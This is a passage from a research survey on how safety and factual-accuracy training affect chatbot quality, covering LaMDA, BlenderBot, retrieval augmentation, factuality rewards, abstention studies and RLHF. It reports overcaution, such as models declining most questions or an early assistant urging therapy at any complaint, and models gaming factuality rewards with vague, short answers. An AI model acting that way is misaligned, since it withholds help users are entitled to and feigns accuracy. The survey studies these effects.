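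This is still evidence that safety training does not turn a model into something like GenericBot, at least when combined with quality training. LaMDA's specificity rose by almost 30 points, whereas it would have fallen if the model had learned to avoid unsafe responses by being vague.

### The missing safety-only version

Comparing a model tuned only for quality with one tuned for both quality and safety would measure the effect of safety training. If quality training alone would have raised specificity to 82%, and safety training then lowered it to 77.1%, the published figures would show only the overall gain of 27 points, not the loss of about five. They would be the same if safety training had caused no loss.

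LaMDA's safety threshold applies only when the model chooses a reply, so researchers could easily have switched it off and had people rate the same model without it. This would have shown how filtering replies affects conversational quality, but not any effect of removing unsafe dialogue from the 800,000 training turns.

Later in 2022, DeepMind tested some of these components separately on its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) compares training on people's preferences alone with training on both preferences and safety rules, and measures the effect of choosing among several candidate replies.

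Differences in how responses were selected also complicate the comparison of LaMDA before and after fine-tuning. Both versions generated 16 candidates for each message. For the pre-trained model, the system picked one using only its length and the probability the model assigned to it. The tuned model ranked its candidates by predicted sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, the same qualities that raters then judged.

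Choosing better among candidate replies can make a large difference without changing how the model writes. For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 20 candidates, instead of generating just one, raised SSA by about 10 points. Some of LaMDA's gain in specificity probably also came from better selection. Users benefit either way, since they see only the chosen reply. But if much of the gain came from selection, the scores are weaker evidence of how fine-tuning changed the replies that the model tends to write.

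### Quality in small talk, safety under provocation

The team measured quality, safety and groundedness on different conversations. For quality, LaMDA replied to the 1,477 short snippets from the Meena test, which are mostly small talk about things like hobbies, feelings and favourite films. For safety, it replied to 1,458 provocative turns held back from the adversarial dialogues. For groundedness, it replied to 784 turns from an older dataset of conversations about factual topics.

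The results therefore don't show how interesting LaMDA was when someone provoked it, which is when safety training should matter most. The BlenderBot experiments had the same limitation. A rule against divisive opinions or medical advice would rarely affect small talk, so LaMDA could have become much duller on politics or health without any drop in SSI.

In the published examples, the fine-tuned LaMDA responded to a request for filthy jokes with a clean one about how many tickles it takes to make an octopus laugh. When asked to flirt, it said it couldn't flirt for its life. When a user wanted to know how to poison their girlfriend, it told them not to and asked what the problem was. These replies are safer than the pre-trained model's without being stock refusals. Others are less impressive. LaMDA suggested that someone who felt depressed watch a stand-up show and forget about it, while the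 pre-trained model suggested calling a friend or, if nothing else worked, seeing a psychiatrist. Google selected these examples, so they don't show how often the model responded this way.

Thoppilan and colleagues designed the safety test to be especially difficult, so a score of 95.2% doesn't mean that 1 in 20 replies would be unsafe in ordinary use. But as with BlenderBot's best filter, the provocations came from the same collection effort as the training data and did not target the finished model.

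Three raters per reply may also be too few, and crowdworkers may be too lenient. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people rate 350 of the conversations that Google had collected for LaMDA's safety training, and dropped 19 raters for careless work. The majority disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations, mostly by judging safe what the experts judged unsafe. The researchers had picked about equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, so disagreement would probably be rarer in a typical sample. If crowdworkers are too lenient in general, all of LaMDA's safety scores are too high. The improvement from 88.0% to 95.2% is more trustworthy than either figure, because raters applied the same rules to both versions.

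### Single replies and long conversations

Raters judged LaMDA's quality one reply at a time, which can hide faults that build up over a conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues found that about a third of long chats with the basic version of Meena contained repetition towards the end, even though its individual replies scored well.

One published chat shows how safety training could cause such a fault. LaMDA gives the user Ford's share price, then declines to say whether to buy the stock. The user keeps pressing it with messages like "do it", and LaMDA apologizes in four consecutive replies, the last two of which begin with the same two sentences. Google presents the chat as an example of politely declining to give financial advice. Each reply would probably pass as sensible on its own, but the repetition is tedious, even allowing for how little the user gave LaMDA to respond to.

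Thoppilan and colleagues also mention faults that the quality scores don't capture. LaMDA might repeatedly promise to answer a question later, try to end the conversation too early, or make up details about the user. They don't report how often these faults occurred or whether fine-tuning made them more common.

More recent models also do worse over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was 39% lower on average when users revealed what they wanted gradually instead of all at once. *TurnWise* (2026) found a similar weakness in general chat, and narrowed the gap by up to 12% by training on artificial multi-turn conversations. Both results suggest that LaMDA's scores on short snippets are a poor guide to its performance in long conversations, though neither concerns safety training.

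### The human comparison

Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers write replies to samples of the test conversations. LaMDA scored close to the crowdworkers on several measures and higher on interestingness, but it remained well below them on safety and groundedness.

The human scores are a weak benchmark for interestingness. Google asked the crowdworkers to be interesting but gave them little training and no extra pay for good replies, so they had little reason to be witty when replying to strangers' conversations. In the earlier Meena study, human replies to the same 1,477 snippets scored 94% on sensibleness but only 69% on specificity, 10 points below the full LaMDA. LaMDA may have been more specific than unmotivated crowdworkers, but this doesn't mean it was a better conversation partner than someone who wanted to talk.

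### Mount Everest and music recommendations

The team also compared the pre-trained and fully tuned models by having each play two roles in chats with crowdworkers. Other workers rated the replies, counting one as helpful only if it was both useful and correct. In one role, the model pretended to be Mount Everest and taught facts about itself, prepared only by an opening message in which it introduced itself as the mountain. In the other, it recommended music after a few sample exchanges.

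| Role and model | Helpful replies | Replies that fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Everest, pre-trained | 18% | 85% |
| Everest, LaMDA | 65% | 91% |
| Music, pre-trained | 31% | 84% |
| Music, LaMDA | 57% | 89% |

The four sets of chats contained 600 turns in total, or about 150 each if the team split them evenly. The gains in helpfulness are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences of five or six points in how well replies fit the role could be. There is no sign that fine-tuning made LaMDA worse at playing a character.

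Safety and helpfulness sometimes improved together. When a user asked the pre-trained model, which was playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information yet. The reply was rude, which Google counted as a safety problem, and it did not answer the question. The fine-tuned model, LaMDA, said that it was over 29,000 feet tall.

Most of the gain in helpfulness may have had little to do with safety, though. LaMDA could look up facts and provide links, which the pre-trained model had never learned to do, and for the music role the team also adjusted the ranking to favour replies with YouTube links. But about 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source, and about 7% of its music replies contained a broken link.

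## Training for factual accuracy and its effect on conversation, 2021 to 2026

Training LaMDA to check its claims with a search system did not make its small talk noticeably worse. Other researchers have tried to reduce false claims by giving a model documents to consult before each reply, or by using further training to discourage such claims without providing documents. Either method can make a model duller, because it may recite the documents it is given or say less after the further training.

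### Replying from retrieved documents

Language models often make up plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce it by giving a chatbot passages from Wikipedia, a method called retrieval-augmented dialogue. A neural network called an encoder turns every passage into a list of numbers in advance. When a user sends a message, the system encodes the conversation too and picks the passages that match it best, usually five. The model then generates its reply from these passages and the conversation.

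Designs differ in how they combine the passages. In one called RAG-Sequence, the probability of a reply *y* of *m* tokens, given the conversation *x* and the retrieved passages *z*, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

where p(*z* | *x*) reflects how well a passage matches the conversation. RAG-Token swaps the sum and the product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

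RAG-Sequence therefore favours replies that a single passage supports throughout, while RAG-Token can take each word from a different passage. Suppose two passages about different footballers match equally well. Given the first passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "France" and then 0.9 to "1977". Given the second, it assigns 0.9 to "England" and then 0.9 to "1931". In each case, it assigns 0.1 to the other passage's words. The reply "France, 1931", which mixes the two passages, has a probability of 0.09 under RAG-Sequence but 0.25 under RAG-Token.

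Shuster and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with and without retrieval on conversations in which one person could consult Wikipedia. When a user mentioned liking the French footballer Thierry Henry, the version without retrieval replied that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. A version with retrieval correctly gave his birth year, 1977, and his nationality.

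Researchers from the same laboratory then rated 100 replies from each version on topics absent from the training conversations. The table shows the results, in percent, for the baseline and five of the eight retrieval versions.

| Version | Engaging | Some correct information | Some false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 85.5 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| RAG-Sequence, 5 passages | 71.2 | 94.9 | 9.6 |
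| RAG-Token, 5 passages | 77.4 | 93.2 | 17.0 |
| RAG-Token, 25 passages | 81.9 | 88.7 | 21.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, 5 passages | 78.0 | 96.1 | 7.9 |
| Separate retrieval for each turn, 5 passages | 85.0 | 94.0 | 21.0 |

Retrieval greatly reduced false statements in all eight versions. Shuster and colleagues concluded that improving factual accuracy does not seem to reduce conversational ability. They attributed slight drops in engagingness to some models sticking too closely to the retrieved text.

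All eight retrieval versions scored below the baseline on engagingness, by 7 points on average and by 14 at worst. With only 100 replies each, most of the individual drops could be due to chance. All eight were also compared with the same baseline, so they would all look worse if the baseline replies happened to be unusually engaging. But among the retrieval versions, the four with the fewest false statements were rated engaging 75% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the four with the most. This suggests that sticking closely to the sources made replies somewhat duller.

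The loss seems avoidable, though. The version that retrieved passages separately for each turn of the conversation was almost as engaging as the baseline and gave less than a third as many false replies.

### BlenderBot 3 and its predecessors

The same laboratory, by then part of Meta, later built search into a public chatbot. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe a single model that first decides whether the last message calls for a search. If so, it writes a query, extracts a relevant sentence from the results, and uses that sentence to write a reply. If not, it can draw on notes from earlier in the conversation.

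Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each of five bots and marked every reply as they went, about 800 replies per bot. They also rated each conversation out of 5 at the end. BlenderBot 1, the 2020 model from the safety experiments, is the only one that can't search. SeeKeR is a research model from the same group.

| Bot | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Knowledgeable and engaging | Final rating |
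|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 4.32 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 22.4% | 4.11 |
| SeeKeR | 41.0% | 3.8% | 84.0% | 30.7% | 4.34 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3B | 46.3% | 3.3% | 89.0% | 38.6% | 4.27 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175B | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 39.0% | 4.45 |

The more knowledgeable bots gave engaging replies less often. The largest BlenderBot 3 model gave knowledgeable replies three times as often as BlenderBot 1 and made fewer than half as many factual errors, but its share of engaging replies was six percentage points lower.

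The newer bots were about as engaging as the older ones in ordinary chat, but less engaging when they brought in facts. Among replies that raters did not call knowledgeable, 90% to 94% were engaging for each of the five bots. Among knowledgeable replies, the share was at least 95% for the first two BlenderBots, but 84% for the largest BlenderBot 3 and 75% for SeeKeR.

People did not seem to mind the factual interruptions much by the end of the conversation. BlenderBot 3 had the highest final rating, although its lead over BlenderBot 1 was not statistically significant. In a separate test, crowdworkers asked the bots for help with a task that required information from the internet, and judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 24.8% of BlenderBot 1's. Facts that interrupt a friendly chat may be what people want when they have a question.

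These comparisons don't isolate the effect of search, because the bots also differ in training data and the largest BlenderBot 3 has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the smaller one. The 2021 experiment is better evidence about the effect of search because its versions started from the same model.

The BlenderBot 3 paper also compared the bot with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search, on questions about recent news. Raters found BlenderBot 3 more specific in 76% of comparisons but split almost evenly on which reply was truer. InstructGPT more often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic lately, which avoids false claims without requiring any knowledge of the news.

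### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Developers who want to train a model to be accurate from memory need to score its accuracy automatically. The usual method has a language model split an answer into separate claims, find evidence for each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that describes the Japanese Empress's flag as square, with a chrysanthemum design on a white background. The sentence contains three claims, about the shape, the design and the background. If the evidence supports two of them, the sentence's precision is 2/3.

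Precision alone favors short answers because it doesn't penalize omissions. HalluLens also measures recall at 32, the number of supported claims divided by 32, and combines the two in an F1 score. If one model makes 5 claims about a cyclone, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 30 are supported, their precision is 100% and 75%. Their recall is 16% and 94%, so their F1 scores are 27% and 83%.

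When a factuality score counts supported claims, a model can score well with an answer that few people would want to read. It can add true statements that have nothing to do with the question, or replace specific claims with vague ones that are hard to get wrong.

### What ordinary training does to accuracy

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on answers it had written with retrieved documents made it less accurate when it answered without them. Before this training, 55.4% of the claims in the model's biographies were correct with retrieval and 39.1% without. Fine-tuning on the retrieval-based biographies lowered its accuracy without retrieval to 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory. Preference training that favoured the retrieval-based biographies lowered accuracy to 23.5%. The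 model probably learned to state the kind of detail it would need a source to know.

Lin and colleagues then studied a 70-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on human-written answers. Preference training for following instructions made its answers longer and more popular. Its biographies then averaged 24.6 correct claims, up from 21.1, but also 35.0 errors, up from 26.8.

Preference training for accuracy alone reduced errors to 23.9 per biography, but it also reduced correct claims to 19.8. AlpacaEval uses a language model to pick the better of two answers to each of 805 varied instructions. On this test, the accuracy-trained model beat the instruction-trained one only 40.8% of the time. Its answers were about a fifth shorter, and the judging model may simply have favored longer ones.

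FLAME, the combined method, trains on both kinds of preference but applies the accuracy training only to questions that call for facts. The resulting model won 51.2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the instruction-trained one, essentially a tie. It made 28.5 errors per biography instead of 35.0, with slightly more correct claims. In a similar version of the method, extending the accuracy training to every instruction, including requests for stories, lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Much of the drop in win rate from accuracy training may therefore come from applying it to requests that don't call for facts.

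### Rewarding an answer only if nothing is wrong

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers during training and learns from the reward each one receives. Their reward is binary. A second model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

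$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model π drifts away from the original model π<sub>ref</sub>. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

VeriScore, the reward used for comparison, scores answers claim by claim. The model, Qwen3-8B, had already had ordinary post-training, so the baseline was a capable assistant. AlpacaEval here measures how often a language model preferred the tested model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, adjusted for length.

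| Version of Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Claim-by-claim reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |

The binary reward cut false claims slightly more than the claim-by-claim reward did, and it barely lowered the AlpacaEval score. The model's biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it dropped were false.

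The claim-by-claim version lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues found that it tended to write superficial, high-level answers, which are hard to contradict. When they instead rewarded the model for overall quality, as judged by another language model, it made more false claims than before (last row).

A binary reward still leaves an incentive to say less, because a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error. When the drift penalty was too weak, the model produced brief, uninformative answers. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the stable AlpacaEval score is partly a result of this stopping rule.

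The claim-by-claim reward may also have been a weak baseline. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version with extra terms for detail and relevance, which its designers included to prevent overly short answers. Chen and colleagues do not describe any such terms in their version.

Later results suggest that making a reward binary isn't enough to preserve answer quality. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a reward of 1 if every sentence in its answer had support and 0 otherwise. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But its answers covered less of what the questions called for, scoring 0.334 instead of 0.459 on a checklist of key points. Its win rate in creative writing, judged by GPT-4.1, fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

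This reward was harsher than the one Chen and colleagues used because it penalized any unsupported claim, even a true one, rather than only contradictions. That may explain the difference, although the two teams also used different training questions and tests.

Wang and colleagues recovered the loss by paying the model for content as well. For each question, language models drew up a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The new reward was

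$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R$$

where *G* is 1 if every sentence has support, *C* is the checklist score, and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. An answer with one unsupported sentence now still earned credit for what it covered. The model's creative-writing win rate rose to 29.2%, above where it had started, and 27.3% of its answers were fully supported. Its factual gain was therefore less than a third as large as under the strict reward.

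These experiments measure how useful or well written a single answer is, usually with another language model doing the scoring. They don't measure how engaging the answers are, and nobody chatted with the resulting models. A model that gives shorter, vaguer answers would probably be less interesting to talk to, but no human ratings here confirm it.

### Models that decline to answer

Declining to answer is useful when the model would otherwise have been wrong. After training with the binary reward, which counts "I don't know" as a success, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues made the model guess, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost any knowledge.

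Other models decline far too much. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models short questions with answers in Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen in training. HalluLens reports the hallucination rate only among questions that a model tried to answer. On that measure, Llama-3.1-405B was the best of the 13, at 26.8%, and GPT-4o scored 45.2%. The picture changes when the results cover every question:

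| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30.1% | 17.9% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.8% | 40.2% | 20.0% |

Llama-3.1-405B had a low hallucination rate but left more than half of the questions unanswered. GPT-4o gave far more correct answers but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Of the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the newer one declined much less often and, as a result, gave about 10 more correct answers and 22 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The comparison can't show which training step made some of the models so cautious.

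Researchers disagree about how precisely training can control how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can control this directly by adjusting the reward for "I don't know", and that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. But according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), recent studies found that models answer a similar share of questions even under different incentives. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to be helpful tend to answer even unanswerable questions, and that fine-tuning for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining.

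### How people rate "I am unable to answer"

Users may dislike abstention even when it protects them from a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 responses to general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others deliberately false, but depending on the group, none, two or four of the 18 instead said that the AI was unable to answer. Half of the people who saw these refusals were also given a reason for each one, either that the AI had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

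The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (completely satisfied).

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

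People preferred a false answer to a refusal by a wide margin in every group. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on another five-point scale, so they had not simply mistaken them for true. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when there were two refusals, but by only 0.18 points when there were four, which was not statistically significant.

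People rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused no more accurate than those of a system that always replied, although Nahar and colleagues had considered that refusing might make a system seem more careful. Overall ratings for qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and friendliness also did not differ significantly between the groups. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that never refused more highly.

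The experiment probably exaggerates how much people prefer false answers to refusals. The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves, wrong answers had no consequences for them, and they didn't learn which answers were false until the end. Someone who had acted on false legal advice might well wish that the AI had declined to answer. The participants rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", wording that almost guarantees a low score for a refusal. The refusals were all for lack of knowledge, and people may react differently to refusals for safety reasons.

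Even so, developers often collect ratings under similar conditions, from people who judge a response immediately and never find out whether it was true. A model trained on the satisfaction scores from this experiment would learn to guess.

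## Helpfulness and harmlessness in preference training, 2021 to 2026

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model to predict which of two replies people would choose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they report its scores for two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. The model scored a confident explanation with several errors much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing.

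Developers train dialogue models to score well with models that predict which replies raters will prefer. If raters choose evasive replies as the safest, the dialogue model learns to be evasive, and if they choose whichever reply does what the user asks, it learns to comply with harmful requests.

### How RLHF works

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn GPT-3, a pre-trained model with up to 175 billion parameters, into an assistant called InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written. The contractors then ranked four to nine model replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four replies gives six pairs, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one.

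The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, *r*, for each reply. The difference between two rewards gives the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than the other response's, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If it is 2 higher, the prediction rises to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

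In the last step, the dialogue model is trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores for its replies. This can go wrong because the reward model is imperfect and reflects people's weaknesses, including a liking for flattery. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a dialogue model using one reward model and scored its replies with the other as well. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one.

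Developers therefore usually subtract the same drift penalty that Chen and colleagues used when training for factual accuracy. Written out for a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of reply *y* before and after this training, and the sum multiplied by β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The best possible model is

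$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Training can't change *Z*, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π\*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this result to train the dialogue model directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.

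### How a safety reward can make a model bland

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a message, one lively and safe, one lively but unsafe, and one bland and safe. The table shows their probabilities before training and at the optimum for each of two rewards, with β = 0.5.

| Reply | Before training | Reward of 1 for safety | Reward of 1 for safety and 1 for liveliness |
|---|---|---|---|
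| Lively and safe | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Lively and unsafe | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Bland and safe | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

A reward for safety alone multiplies each safe reply's probability by e<sup>1/0.5</sup>, or about 7.39. The three resulting values are 2.22, 0.50 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 4.19, gives the probabilities in the table. The share of safe replies rises from 50% to 88%, but the share of bland replies also rises, from 20% to 35%.

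Training makes the model blander because most of its lively replies were unsafe, and training makes unsafe replies less likely. The reward is no higher for bland replies than for lively safe ones. Lively safe replies were one and a half times as likely as bland ones before training and remain so afterwards. Even if training removed every unsafe reply, only 40% of replies would be bland.

Because of the penalty, the model doesn't give the lively safe reply every time. Doing so would earn the full reward of 1, but subtracting the penalty of 0.60 would leave 0.40. The mixture in the table earns a reward of 0.88 with a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72.

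Adding a reward for liveliness cuts the bland share to 7%, but it also rewards the unsafe reply, whose share rises from 12% to 17%. Doubling the safety reward to 2 would lower the unsafe share to 3%, with 8% of replies bland and 89% both lively and safe. A model can therefore become both safer and livelier, provided that it sometimes writes lively safe replies and the reward model scores them highly.

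Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, which made the penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary. How far their model drifted therefore depended mainly on how long they trained it. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated replies highest with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and rated them poorly with no penalty or with β at 2.

### The alignment tax

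Some of the first measurements of an alignment tax used a prompt rather than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each model's input. With this prompt, small models did worse on two tests of Python programming, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. Models of all sizes did slightly worse on Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word.

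Askell and colleagues also had people chat with the models, but they left out a model with no prompt because it probably wouldn't have kept to a conversational format. Their evidence about an alignment tax therefore comes only from exam-style tests.

InstructGPT showed much larger losses. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. Higher scores are better on every test.

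| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pre-training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and reasoning with numbers (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy, in the last column, was to keep training the model to predict ordinary text during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the model for giving high probability to passages from GPT-3's pre-training data:

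$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pre-training data}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

where γ sets how much these passages count. This removed most of the tax in the table, but it worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, the score then recovered only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength didn't restore the lost scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. The penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, so it may do little to preserve skills that those prompts don't use.

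The exam scores are a poor guide to which model people preferred. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Adding the pre-training updates made little difference to their preferences, even though it raised the reading comprehension score by 18 points. These ratings also measure conversation only indirectly, since 8.4% of the prompts were chat and most of the rest asked for a piece of writing, an answer or some ideas.

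InstructGPT is also a poor test of safety training. During training, contractors put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the model would give tips on stealing from a grocery store. Unless the prompt asked for respectful text, its output was about as toxic as GPT-3's. The version trained only on replies the contractors wrote was the least toxic, but raters liked its output least and thought it followed least well from the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that this version might be writing very short or broken text, which would lower toxicity without making the model better to talk to.

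Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could hedge too much, a fault that would matter in conversation. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors and possible outcomes. This answer was tedious, but better than GPT-3's, which said that the pumpkin would attract the cannonball like a magnet. The researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. They chose this example to show the fault and didn't measure how common it was.

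### When the safest reply is a refusal

Bai and colleagues trained one version of their 52-billion-parameter model for helpfulness alone and another for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They had people talk to both versions, a comparison that was missing for LaMDA.

Crowdworkers produced the preference data in open-ended chats. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In some chats, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* reply, to explore how badly it might behave. The main dataset had about 96,000 choices of the first kind and 44,000 of the second.

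The preferences in the helpfulness and harmlessness data were nearly opposite. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people considered less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting which reply they considered more helpful. People usually preferred replies that did what the user asked in the helpfulness chats but rejected them in the harmlessness chats.

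Early versions of the assistant became overly cautious and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on a provocative prompt by replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving useful answers.

Because workers always continued with the more harmful reply, the data also contained few examples of how a good conversation might go after a provocation. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it, but their data mostly contained examples of what to avoid.

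In the earlier example, suppose raters consider the bland reply the safest of all, so that its reward is 1.5 instead of 1, and liveliness earns nothing. The bland reply's share then rises to 60%, compared with 35% when both safe replies earned the same reward. The lively safe reply's share falls to 33%, barely more than before training, and no amount of extra training with this reward would restore it.

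Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Changing the balance of prompts let them produce models that avoided every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged with them. The amount of safety data can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests.

When crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness alone, they preferred the version trained only to be helpful over the final assistant, which was also trained to be harmless. The helpful-only version was far easier to provoke into harmful replies. People chose between the models' replies as they chatted, so the result measures conversation. But they chose the more helpful reply, which may not be the one that made them want to keep talking.

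Another comparison, however, showed no sign that harmlessness training made replies worse, at least on the prompts tested, which were not very adversarial. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose example conversations, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' final replies with the models' replies. The crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time, and the purely helpful model's replies 51% of the time. The team suggested that the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually asked.

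### Does the tax disappear in larger models?

Bai and colleagues tested how RLHF affected models' general knowledge, science knowledge, common sense and ability to predict how a passage continues. It lowered the average score of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no solved examples, and about the same when it contained some. The small models may have been at a disadvantage because nearly all the replies in the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models.

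InstructGPT is more than three times as large as the biggest of these models, yet it lost up to 18 points on the tests in the table, so size can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. InstructGPT lost the most points on tests where it had to write a translation or an answer, while many of Anthropic's tests only required choosing from a list.

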